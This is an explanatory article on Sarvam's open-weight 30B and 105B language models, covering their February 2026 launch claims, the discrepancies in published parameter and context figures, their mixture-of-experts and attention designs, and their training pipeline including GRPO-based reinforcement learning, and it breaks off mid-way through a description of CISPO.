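# Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B: India's Open-Weight Language Models and the Evidence on Them

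## The launch and the background needed to follow it

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are large language models, programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write. Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, announced them on 18 February 2026 and released them for anyone to download on 6 March. It trained both in India, on computing subsidised by the Indian government, and built them to work in English and the 22 "scheduled" languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. Sarvam 30B has about 30 billion parameters, the values a model adjusts during training to store what it learns, and Sarvam 105B has 105 billion.

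A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, so a question, any documents supplied with it and the answer must all fit inside. Both Sarvam models are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. These steps usually help with maths and programming, but they use more tokens, which adds time and expense. Both models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks ("experts"). The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation each token takes.

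Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a list of competition maths problems with known answers, or a set of programming tasks that a computer marks by running the code. Nearly all of Sarvam's claims at the launch were about benchmarks.

### The announcement in February

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted delegations from more than 80 countries and noted that the summit was the first in the series hosted by a Global South country. Several Indian developers presented models there. On the third day, Sarvam's co-founder and chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, introduced the 30B and the 105B. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, reported that the company promised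 to release both openly to give developers, businesses and government agencies an alternative to foreign systems.

Kumar described different uses for the two models. The 30B, with a context window of 32,000 tokens, was meant to handle large volumes of conversation. He called it "the efficient work horse that will run at scale", as quoted in The Federal's *All you need to know about Sarvam AI, the AI Summit ‘rockstar’*, and spoke of a billion conversations a day. The 105B, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, was meant for longer reasoning and for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over several steps with tools such as web search.

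Sarvam's demonstrations focused more on reach than on reasoning. The company showed a chatbot named Vikram, after the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, who founded India's space programme. It conversed in Hindi, Punjabi and other Indian languages, and Padmanabhan also described an interaction on a basic phone with a physical keypad. The 30B can't run on such a phone, although The Federal took the description to mean that it could. Even at half a byte per parameter, 30 billion parameters fill about 15 gigabytes, far more than a keypad phone can hold. If the 30B was answering, it was running on a server and the phone was carrying the call. That is still useful to demonstrate in a country where many people would rather speak to a machine than type.

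Outlook Business listed the six models that Sarvam compared with the 30B on maths and programming tests: Google's Gemma 27B, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, OLMo 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron-30B, Alibaba's Qwen-30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All are downloadable and have roughly the same total size. The Gemma and Mistral models are easier to beat on such tests because the versions used are not reasoning models. Sarvam acknowledged this in March in a note under its table of results, and said it had included them for completeness.

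Kumar made more ambitious claims for the 105B, which the news agency IANS reported in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals* (2026), published by Lokmat Times. He said the model beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from the year before with about 600 billion parameters, on several benchmarks. He also said it cost less than Google's Gemini Flash and did better on many benchmarks, and that it was stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks in Indian languages.

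### The release in March

Sarvam kept its promise sixteen days later. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives the date as 6 March, as does API Evangelist's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (2026), an industry news feed's entry for Sarvam's announcement. Sarvam posted the files on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository for AI models and datasets, and on Hugging Face, the site where most developers worldwide look for models and datasets.

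Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are open-weight models, a more exact term than "open source", which Sarvam and most of the press use. Open-weight means the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, whether or not it has also published the data and code that produced them. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and resell the models, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence and its notices. A bank or a state government can therefore run Sarvam 105B on its own machines without asking Sarvam, and outsiders can test the same parameters the company did.

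Some of the figures Kumar gave at the launch differ from those Sarvam AI published with the model files. Kumar had said that the 30B activates 1 billion parameters for each token and the 105B 9 billion. Sarvam AI's notes to the files give 2.4 billion for the 30B, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and 10.3 billion for the 105B. The difference is slight for the 105B, but the published figure for the 30B, whose selling point is that it is cheap to run, is more than double the announced one. The 30B's context window also grew. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many developers, listed it at 65,000 tokens in April, about twice what Sarvam had said in February.

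These are the models the press and most testers discussed for the rest of the year. On 22 November, Kumar announced Sarvam-105B-1711, a revised set of weights for the larger model, as Faisal reported in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance* (2026).

### The company and its earlier models

Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam in August 2023, according to Sarvam AI, or in July, according to IANS. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) reports that Kumar, an adjunct teacher at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, had co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source initiative for AI in Indian languages. It also reports that Raghavan had been chief product manager and biometric architect of Aadhaar, the identity system that covers most of India's population. In December 2023 the company raised $41 million from Lightspeed, Peak XV and Khosla Ventures,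 a small sum by the standards of the field. The core group that builds the language models is also small, with about 15 people, the founders told Business Today.

Sarvam AI released its first products, in ten Indian languages, on 13 August 2024 (*Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India*, 2024). They included Sarvam-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that Sarvam had trained from scratch, according to McKay's *Sarvam AI Launches Open-Weights Sarvam-2B Model and Suite of AI Products*. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters. The alternative, further training a model that another organisation has already trained, costs far less because most of the learning has already happened.

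In October 2024, Sarvam AI released Sarvam 1, another 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for the same ten languages and English. Training took five days on 1,024 processors, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*. A model of that size can translate and answer simple questions, but nobody would have compared it with the large laboratories' reasoning models.

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a national language model under the IndiaAI Mission, its programme of subsidised computing. On 23 May Sarvam released its next model, Sarvam-M, which was much bigger than its last, with 24 billion parameters. The M stands for Mistral, because Sarvam took Mistral Small, an openly licensed French model, and trained it further on Indian languages, maths and code, rather than training a model from scratch. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes the steps in detail. The result was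 clearly better than Mistral Small in Indian languages, but some people ridiculed it. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reports that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, pointed out that people had downloaded it 23 times in its first two days, and wrote that nobody was asking for "a marginally improved 24B Indic language model". Others answered that two days of downloads are a poor measure, and that Indian startups had little access to the best processors.

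That episode explains why "from scratch" mattered so much in February 2026. The complaint against Sarvam-M was partly about demand and partly about origin. The government's chosen company had adapted it from a French model, which fit poorly with talk of a national capability. Sarvam had already built Sarvam 1 and Sarvam-2B from scratch, so Business Today went too far in calling the 30B and 105B India's first homegrown foundational models. What was new was their scale. The 105B has about fifty times as many parameters as Sarvam 1 and about six times as many as Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that the academic consortium BharatGen also built from scratch and brought to the same summit.

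### Why Indian languages are hard for general models

Sarvam counts 12 scripts among the 22 scheduled languages. Its earlier models covered ten of these languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Punjabi), which are the mother tongues of over 70 per cent of Indians, or about a billion people. Written material is much harder to find for some of the other twelve, such as Santali and Manipuri.

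Language models learn mostly from text on the web, which has too little suitable text even for major languages. When Sarvam AI prepared the data for Sarvam 1, it found that the best open collection of Indian-language text consisted mostly of web pages, many of them short and repetitive, with little on science or programming. So it generated more text with other models. This filled the gap in volume, but the quality of the generated text is limited by how well those models know the language.

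Script is a second handicap. The tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, learns its pieces from a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps English words whole but splits words in other scripts into several pieces. Inc42's *Sarvam AI Launches Indic Language Model ‘Sarvam-1’* gives the example of "apple", which is one token in English but perhaps four to eight in some Indian languages. Sarvam AI reported that existing multilingual models typically need four to eight tokens per word for Indian languages, against an average of 1.4 for English. At those rates, a window of 32,000 tokens holds about 23,000 words of English but only 4,000 to 8,000 words of an Indian language, and the user waits longer and pays more for an answer of the same length.

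The third difficulty is that people often don't write the way textbooks do. The company prepared Sarvam-M's training data in three forms to reflect everyday usage: native script, code-mixed text and romanized text. Code-mixed text uses English words in an Indian-language sentence, as in Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English. Romanized text, which is common in messaging, is an Indian language written in Latin letters. The forms can overlap. For example, one of the company's romanized Bengali prompts asks for code with the words "ekta function likhun", or "write a function". Romanized spelling has no fixed standard, so one Hindi word can be spelled several ways, and a model trained on plenty of Hindi in its native script may hardly recognise it.

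A test that Sarvam AI ran on Mistral Small, before and after adapting it, shows how much this matters. The original model solved 92 per cent of a set of school-level maths problems in English, 82 per cent of the same problems in Indian languages, and 44 per cent when those languages were written in Latin letters. After Sarvam's further training, the figures were 94, 92 and 82 per cent. So a good part of the weakness comes from a model's training data, and a developer can repair it. Sarvam also tried larger models, one from Meta and two from DeepSeek, and none answered code-mixed or romanized prompts well.

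### What exactly Sarvam claimed

Accounts of the launch differ, sometimes widely, on how the models compare with their rivals. Outlook Business wrote only that Sarvam "compared" the 30B with its six rivals. Padmanabhan wrote that it outperformed several well-known systems in the company's results. *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*, on the government portal India Science and Technology, describes the larger model as "competitive" with Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. This seems to be a mix-up, since Gemma and Mistral appear in Sarvam's tables beside the 30B. IANS reported Kumar as saying that the 30B performs strongly on reasoning benchmarks against models of similar size. He said the 105B was "on par with most other open models" and with several closed ones "of its class".

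Sarvam AI published a written announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, with the weights. It calls both models "globally competitive for their class" and says that the 105B "matches or outperforms most open and closed-source frontier models of its class". "Class" here refers to total parameters. The company's tables compare the 105B with open models of 80 to 120 billion parameters and the 30B with models of 20 to 32 billion. In a separate table for larger systems, Sarvam AI claims only that the 105B "remains competitive" with models of the previous generation. It does not claim to have caught up with the best models of early 2026, and it acknowledges that other laboratories train their newest models with far bigger clusters and budgets.

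The company made bolder claims about Indian languages. It wrote that both models achieve state-of-the-art results on Indian-language benchmarks and outperform models "significantly larger in size". In the notes that accompany the downloads, it claimed the state of the art in 22 Indian languages only "for its model size". A much larger model that wrote better Telugu than Sarvam 105B would count against the first claim but not the second.

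## What the published files show about how the models are built

The files Sarvam released in March include the settings that fix the size of every part of each model, such as the number of layers and the width of each expert. For both models, the parameter count calculated from these settings matches the one Sarvam reports. The same settings can be used to calculate how much memory a long conversation needs, and they show that the active-parameter figures announced in February were too low.

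Sarvam AI's notes on the 105B give most of its settings, and other companies list the rest. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose engineers helped Sarvam make the models run faster, lists 32 layers. The cloud company Vultr's guide, *How to Deploy Sarvam 105b on NVIDIA GPUs*, lists 64 attention heads. ApX's specification sheet, *Sarvam-105B*, gives a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

### How a token passes through the 105B

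Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The 105B starts by looking up each token in a table that holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The list then passes through the 32 layers, and each layer adds its results to it. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward part, a small neural network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, a second table of the same size converts the list into a score for every token that could come next.

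The experts are in the feed-forward parts of the layers. The first layer is dense, meaning it has no experts and every token goes through the same network. Each of the other 31 layers has 128 experts, only some of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. NVIDIA describes the shared expert as handling common features while the others specialise.

A small component called the router decides which experts a token goes to. It holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each expert. To score expert *i*, it multiplies the token's list, x, by the expert's list, wᵢ, number by number, and adds up the products. It then applies a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

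sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ·x))

Next it adds a bias, bᵢ, to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. Each of the eight gets a weight, which depends on the scores without the bias:

gᵢ = 2.5 × sᵢ / (the sum of the eight chosen scores)

The eight experts and the shared expert all process the token, and the layer adds up what they produce. With E for a chosen expert and S for the shared one, the output is:

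y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

The weights of the eight chosen experts always add up to 2.5, so together these experts get 2.5 times the weight of the shared expert. The router selects eight of the 128 experts separately for each token in each layer, from about 1.4 trillion possible combinations.

Sarvam AI confirms the sigmoid and the bias for both models. The division by the sum of the scores appears in a configuration file for an 8-bit compressed copy of the 30B on Hugging Face.

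### Why the router has a bias

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts train on more text, improve faster and receive still more tokens, while the rest hardly learn. Engineers call this routing collapse. It wastes parameters and slows the model down, because the processors that hold the favoured experts have a backlog while the others sit idle.

The older remedy was to add a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises, but this penalty competes with the main aim of predicting text well. Sarvam used "auxiliary-loss-free" balancing, which omits the penalty. In the usual form of this method, the training software counts how many tokens each expert received in a step, then slightly raises the bias of the experts that received too few and lowers the bias of those that received too many.

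Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60 for a token, and only one place is left. If the first has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.03, while the second has a bias of +0.01, the totals are 0.59 and 0.61, so the second expert gets the token. The bias is used only to choose the expert, and the weight of that expert's output still depends on its original score of 0.60.

Sarvam AI reports that scoring experts with a sigmoid instead of a softmax also spread the load better and reduced routing collapse, but it gives no figures for the improvement. A softmax, which many earlier models used, makes all the scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. A sigmoid scores each expert independently.

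### Counting the parameters of the 105B

Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or 25.2 million parameters in total. The network in the dense first layer has the same form but is eight times as wide, at 16,384, so it has 201 million parameters. Each attention part has about 95 million. The following table shows the totals in billions.

| Part of the 105B | Total | Used for each token |
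| --- | --- | --- |
| Routed experts (31 layers, 128 in each, 8 used) | 99.9 | 6.2 |
| Shared experts (31) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention (32 layers) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Routers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Input and output tables | 2.1 | not counted |
| Sum | 106.0 | 10.3 |

Both sums match the figures on Sarvam AI's page for the model, 106 billion parameters in total and 10.3 billion active, so the name "105B" rounds slightly down. The total also confirms that the first layer is dense, since a model with experts in all 32 layers would have about 109 billion parameters.

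The count assumes that the 105B does not compress its queries (the part of attention that searches earlier text). DeepSeek's large models compress theirs to save parameters. If the 105B did the same, to the same size, its active count would be about 9.5 billion. Uncompressed queries give 10.3 billion, so Sarvam probably did not use compression.

Nearly all of the parameters are therefore in experts that any given token doesn't use. The 105B does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, but all 106 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may use any of the experts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 212 gigabytes.

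### The layout of the 30B and the launch figures

Sarvam 30B has the same width and the same number of experts per layer as Sarvam 105B, but its experts are half as wide, it uses fewer of them, and it has far fewer layers.

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 19 (1 dense, 18 with experts) | 32 (1 dense, 31 with experts) |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Experts used per token | 6 of 128, plus 1 shared | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared |
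| Width of each expert | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Width of the dense layer | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Attention | Grouped-query | Multi-head latent |
| Total parameters | 32.2 billion | 106.0 billion |
| Active parameters, without the tables | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |

The name "30B" fits the parameter count without the input and output tables, which add 2.1 billion. The size of the copy that Sarvam AI (2026) posted on AIKosh, 59.92 gigabytes, provides an independent check. If AIKosh uses binary gigabytes of about 1.07 billion bytes, as many sites do, the file holds 32.2 billion parameters at two bytes each.

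The lower active parameter counts reported at launch, 1 billion for the 30B and 9 billion for the 105B, came from Sarvam. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) reproduces a post from Sarvam's account with the 9 billion figure, and IANS attributed the 1 billion figure to the company. The later figures follow from the published settings, but no single way of counting produces both of the earlier ones. The six routed experts in each layer of the 30B total 1.4 billion parameters across all layers, which could be rounded to 1 billion, but the same count for the 105B gives 6.2 billion.

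The 2.4 billion figure still leaves out the output table. To choose the next token, the model has to multiply its list of numbers by that whole table, which has 1.07 billion parameters. The input table takes almost no computation, because the model only looks up one row. Including the output table brings the 30B to 3.4 billion active parameters and the 105B to 11.3 billion. That may be why NVIDIA's *Sarvam*, a page of technical documentation, lists the 30B with 3 billion. The large vocabulary, which Sarvam chose to suit Indian scripts, therefore accounts for almost a third of the smaller model's arithmetic per token but only about a tenth of the larger one's.

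### Two ways to store earlier text

The two models differ most in how they compute attention. In each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. It does this in 64 parallel "heads", each of which can weight the tokens differently.

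The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model writes, so it keeps them in memory. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token. If the 105B kept full keys and values for all its heads, it would store 64 keys of 192 numbers and 64 values of 128 numbers for every token in every layer. At two bytes per number, that comes to:

64 × (192 + 128) × 32 layers × 2 bytes = 1.31 megabytes per token

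A conversation that filled the 128,000-token window would then need 172 gigabytes for its cache alone, which exceeds the combined memory of two 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100 processors.

The 30B avoids this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. It has 64 query heads but only four sets of keys and values, so each set serves 16 heads. Each key or value has 64 numbers, and the cache takes 4 × (64 + 64) × 19 × 2 bytes, or about 19 kilobytes, per token, which is a sixteenth of what 64 separate sets would take. The drawback is less variety, because each group of 16 heads uses the same keys.

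The 105B uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model. Instead of sharing keys and values, it compresses them. For each token, a layer computes a compressed list, c, and a short extra list, r, that carries the token's position. The cache holds only these two. Each head has its own learned tables, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, which recover a key and a value from the compressed list:

key for head *i* = Kᵢc, followed by r (128 + 64 = 192 numbers)

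value for head *i* = Vᵢc (128 numbers)

Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that this adds a multiplication but saves memory. Software can avoid rebuilding the keys by rearranging the calculation. Comparing a query q with the rebuilt key means computing q·(Kᵢc), which equals (Kᵢᵀq)·c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with every compressed list in the cache. The position part must stay separate because it differs for every token, and the shortcut needs one table that works for all of them.

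Sarvam AI lists a "head dimension" of 576 for the 105B without dividing it into parts. The number can be explained by comparison with DeepSeek's models. *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* (McCormick, 2025) gives 512 as the size of the compressed keys and values in DeepSeek-V3. In a configuration file for DeepSeek-R1 on Hugging Face, keys have 192 numbers, as they do in the 105B, and 64 of those carry the position. Adding 512 and 64 gives 576. Sarvam AI says the figure gives each head "higher representational bandwidth", but that is misleading if 576 is the size of the list the model stores, because the keys each head recovers still have 192 numbers.

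With 576 numbers per layer, the cache comes to:

576 × 32 layers × 2 bytes = 36,864 bytes per token

This is about 37 kilobytes, 1/36 the size of the full version, and a conversation that fills the context window needs 4.8 gigabytes instead of 172. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of open models' designs, lists the same figure for the 105B, as 36 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes).

For each token, the 30B stores 512 numbers per layer and the 105B stores 576, so the larger model's cache is bigger mainly because it has more layers. Latent attention gives each of the 105B's 64 heads its own keys and values, from a cache that would otherwise hold only a few shared sets.

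It's less clear whether that produces better answers. Raschka cites DeepSeek's V2 experiments, in which grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention, while latent attention did about as well and sometimes better. He also reports that, in his colleagues' experience, latent attention works well only in large models, and grouped-query attention is easier to get right below about 100 billion parameters. Sarvam's choices fit that rule. Raschka finds the pair especially useful because the same team used a different design for each size. But the models also differ in depth, expert size and training data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of attention.

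### How long a text the models accept

The 105B's context window has stayed at 128,000 tokens since the launch. The 30B's configuration file allows 131,072 tokens, the same as the larger model's, and Raschka's catalogue gives the same number. The figure for the 30B was 32,000 at the launch, and Artificial Analysis listed 65,000. Memory doesn't explain the low launch figure, since even 131,072 tokens would take only 2.6 gigabytes of cache.

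The configuration file sets the maximum number of positions the software will accept, but this does not guarantee that the model makes good use of text that far back. Sarvam AI limited both models to 65,536 tokens in its own benchmark tests. For the 30B, that limit is the safer figure to plan with until someone tests the model on longer documents.

The models also handle position differently. Both use rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Some pairs rotate faster than others, and a setting called the base controls how slow the slowest are. Sarvam AI set the base of the 30B to 8 million, so its slowest pair takes about 31 million tokens to complete a turn. ApX lists a base of 10,000 for the 105B, at which the slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens.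 The 105B therefore also needs YaRN, a method that slows the rotation so that a model trained on shorter texts can work with longer ones.

### The design beside DeepSeek's and other open models

NVIDIA calls the 105B's attention "similar to DeepSeek-V3". Both models also have a shared expert and eight chosen experts per token, and both probably store 576 numbers per layer. They differ in scale. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same layout as V3, has 61 layers, 256 experts in each expert layer, 128 heads and a width of 7,168. Its router first narrows the choice to a few groups of experts, which limits traffic between processors, and then chooses experts from those groups. The 30B's configuration file has only one group, so its router chooses from all 128 experts at once. Sarvam adopted a published design, as is common, but DeepSeek's weights would not fit the sizes of Sarvam's weight tables.

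Neither kind of attention is unusual. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* (Raschka) counts 96 entries with grouped-query attention or a close relative among the 138 in its catalogue, and 36 with some form of latent attention. The Sarvam models add less to these designs than many other 2026 models do. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with ten other releases from January and February. Several limit most layers to a window of recent tokens, or replace most attention layers with ones that keep a running summary of fixed size. Sarvam did neither, so every layer of both models can look at the whole text. Of the ten, Raschka names only MiniMax M2.5 and the small Nanbeige 4.1 as equally traditional.

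In his catalogue, Raschka estimates how much memory each token adds to the cache. The figures below are for one conversation at 16 bits.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Attention | Cache per token | Context window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 30B | 30B, 2.4B | Grouped-query | 19 KiB | 131,072 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35B, 3B | Running summary in three of four layers | 20 KiB | 262,144 |
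| Sarvam 105B | 105B, 10.3B | Latent | 36 KiB | 131,072 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B, 6.6B | Latent | 22.5 KiB | 262,144 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B, 12B | Mostly running summaries | 8 KiB | 1,000,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230B, 10B | Grouped-query | 248 KiB | 196,608 |

The 30B needs little memory per token because it has so few layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one of the models Sarvam compared it with, has 48 layers, and a research model that reuses Qwen's layout needs 96 KiB per token, five times as much as Sarvam's 30B. Having few layers also saves time, since a processor must finish one layer before starting the next but can do the work within a layer in parallel. Raschka suggests that this is why the Chinese laboratory Z.ai gave its GLM-5 fewer layers than its predecessor.

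The 105B has less of an advantage. Mistral Small 4, released ten days later, is slightly larger and also uses latent attention, but stores only 320 numbers per layer. Nemotron 3 Super needs less than a quarter of the 105B's cache and accepts far longer texts. By August, Ling 3.0 Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group, had reduced the cache to 7.9 KiB. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* describes the November revision as a change of weights, so the 105B presumably still has its March layout.

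These differences affect the cost of running a model more than the quality of its answers. Raschka concludes from models released in early 2026 that many designs work well, and that a model's performance probably depends more on its data and training than on its architecture.

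## How the models were trained

Sarvam AI trained both models in three stages. In pre-training, a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting trillions of tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns how to respond to requests by imitating example answers. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Nearly all the public information about these stages comes from the announcement the company published with the weights in March, which names the methods but gives few numbers and no formulas.

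### Pre-training

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that follows in the text. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

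Sarvam trained the 30B on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion, compared with 4 trillion for Sarvam 1, according to the company's entry on AIKosh. The entry gives no reason for training the smaller model on more tokens. Extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run, which would suit a model meant for a billion conversations a day. Each training token also takes about a quarter as much compute for the 30B as for the 105B.

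The training text included web pages, code, maths, specialist reference material and multilingual text. Sarvam chose the proportions after ablations, which are trial runs that change one element at a time, and favoured reasoning, factual accuracy and software. It also generated synthetic text for every category. Sarvam devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but has not disclosed the share for those ten or for the other twelve scheduled languages. Its current documentation lists only those ten and English as the 105B's languages.

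The share of Indian-language text in the training data affects performance. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of NVIDIA's open models, describes tests of mixtures with 10, 20 and 30 per cent Indian-language data on the Lightning model. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 64.6 and then 65.6. The researchers left the effect on English for a later report. A larger share could harm performance in English, since Indian-language text takes the place of other training data.

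Sarvam divided pre-training into a long first phase, mid-training and a long-context extension, but did not say how many tokens it used in each. In mid-training, developers usually switch to a smaller and better selection of text, with more maths, code and worked reasoning. In the extension phase, they train on longer texts. For the 105B, Sarvam gives a factor of 40 for YaRN, the method that adapts the model to longer texts. DeepSeek used the same factor for V3, which it first trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. If Sarvam also started with texts of that length, YaRN would extend the range to about 164,000 tokens, enough to cover the 105B's window of 128,000.

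Sarvam used NVIDIA's NeMo and Megatron-LM software, which splits a model across many processors. The 105B model was too large to train on a single processor. With Adam, the most common training method, the software keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.7 terabytes in all, while an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. According to NVIDIA's customer story *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, and its expensive processors often stood idle while slower machines cleaned up noisy Hinglish text from the web.

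Sarvam reports that the 105B overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early in training", and takes this as a sign of efficient scaling. But one would expect an early lead, because the larger model uses more than four times as much computation per training token. Sarvam has not published training curves, which would show how efficient the scaling was.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the safety data

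After pre-training, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers. Sarvam took many of its prompts from open datasets and used its own models to label them by subject. It found that most open datasets were repetitive and too easy to improve the model much, so it generated more prompts for subjects that were poorly covered or had too few hard questions.

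Sarvam says it produced all the answers "internally" and filtered them for quality. It doesn't say who or what wrote them. They could have come from staff, an earlier Sarvam model or another company's open model running on Sarvam's servers. The data also include records of agents working in simulated environments and real code repositories. The model learns from these records when to call a tool and what to do with the result.

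For safety, Sarvam wrote a taxonomy of risks and a specification of how the model should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that leading laboratories have published for their models. The resulting training examples cover both standard risks and risks specific to India. Sarvam gives no example of an India-specific risk, but a request for a rumour meant to inflame tension between castes would presumably count. Sarvam then used automated red-teaming, in which software generates many prompts meant to make a model misbehave. It paired the prompts that succeeded with safe answers and added them to the training data.

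Sarvam has not published the taxonomy, the specification, the number of safety examples or any safety results. Outsiders can test how the models respond to a dangerous request but can't compare the response with what Sarvam intended. The company also doesn't say which languages the safety examples are in. This matters for these models because refusals learned in English don't always carry over to other languages, let alone to romanized text.

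### Reinforcement learning, step by step

The prompts in this stage cover maths, coding, science, web search and tool use. Where possible, software checks the result, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. For instruction-following, layout and general quality, Sarvam scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It also adjusts the rewards to encourage structured reasoning, short answers and correct tool calls.

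To turn rewards into training, Sarvam built on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software compares each reward with the group's average. In the usual form, the score, or "advantage", of answer *i* is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantages are then:

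right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the tokens in the two right answers more likely and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. If the model had got six right, each right answer would have scored only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so a right answer has more effect when right answers are rare. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward for a prompt, but GRPO uses the group average.

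If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Sarvam therefore used open models and early versions of its own to remove prompts that were trivially easy or never solved. During training, it also varied the number of answers per prompt based on how often the model was solving that prompt at the time.

It treated this as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Here the size of the bag is the total number of answers the system can afford to generate, and the value is the information Sarvam expects to gain from them. Its exact measure of information is unpublished, but a simple substitute is the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, that chance for n answers is:

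1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 40 answers are divided between two prompts, one that the model solves half the time and another that it solves 5 per cent of the time. With 20 answers each, the first prompt is almost certain to get a mix of right and wrong answers, but the second has only a 64 per cent chance. With 8 answers for the first and 32 for the second, the chances are 99 and 81 per cent. The uneven split makes the model much more likely to learn something from the second prompt, while barely reducing the chance for the first.

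Generating answers takes a long time, and some answers are far longer than others. If every processor waited for the last answer before the next update, many would sit idle. In Sarvam's asynchronous system, some processors generate answers while others update the model. Some answers therefore come from a slightly older version of the model, so Sarvam limits how old they can be. NVIDIA also used GRPO and separated generation from training for Nemotron 3 Super, so Sarvam's arrangement is mainstream.

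The training formula has to correct for the remaining difference between versions. For each token, it uses the ratio:

ρ = (the token's probability now) / (its probability when the model wrote it)

The original form of GRPO limits the effect of this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a correct answer contains the word "wait", where the model stops to check its work. If the probability of that token was 0.02 when the model wrote it and is now 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, which is over the limit. The token then drops out of the update, even though that step may have led to the right answer.

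CISPO, a method that the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, limits the weight but keeps the token. Each token contributes:

min(ρ, limit) × A × ln(the token's probability now)

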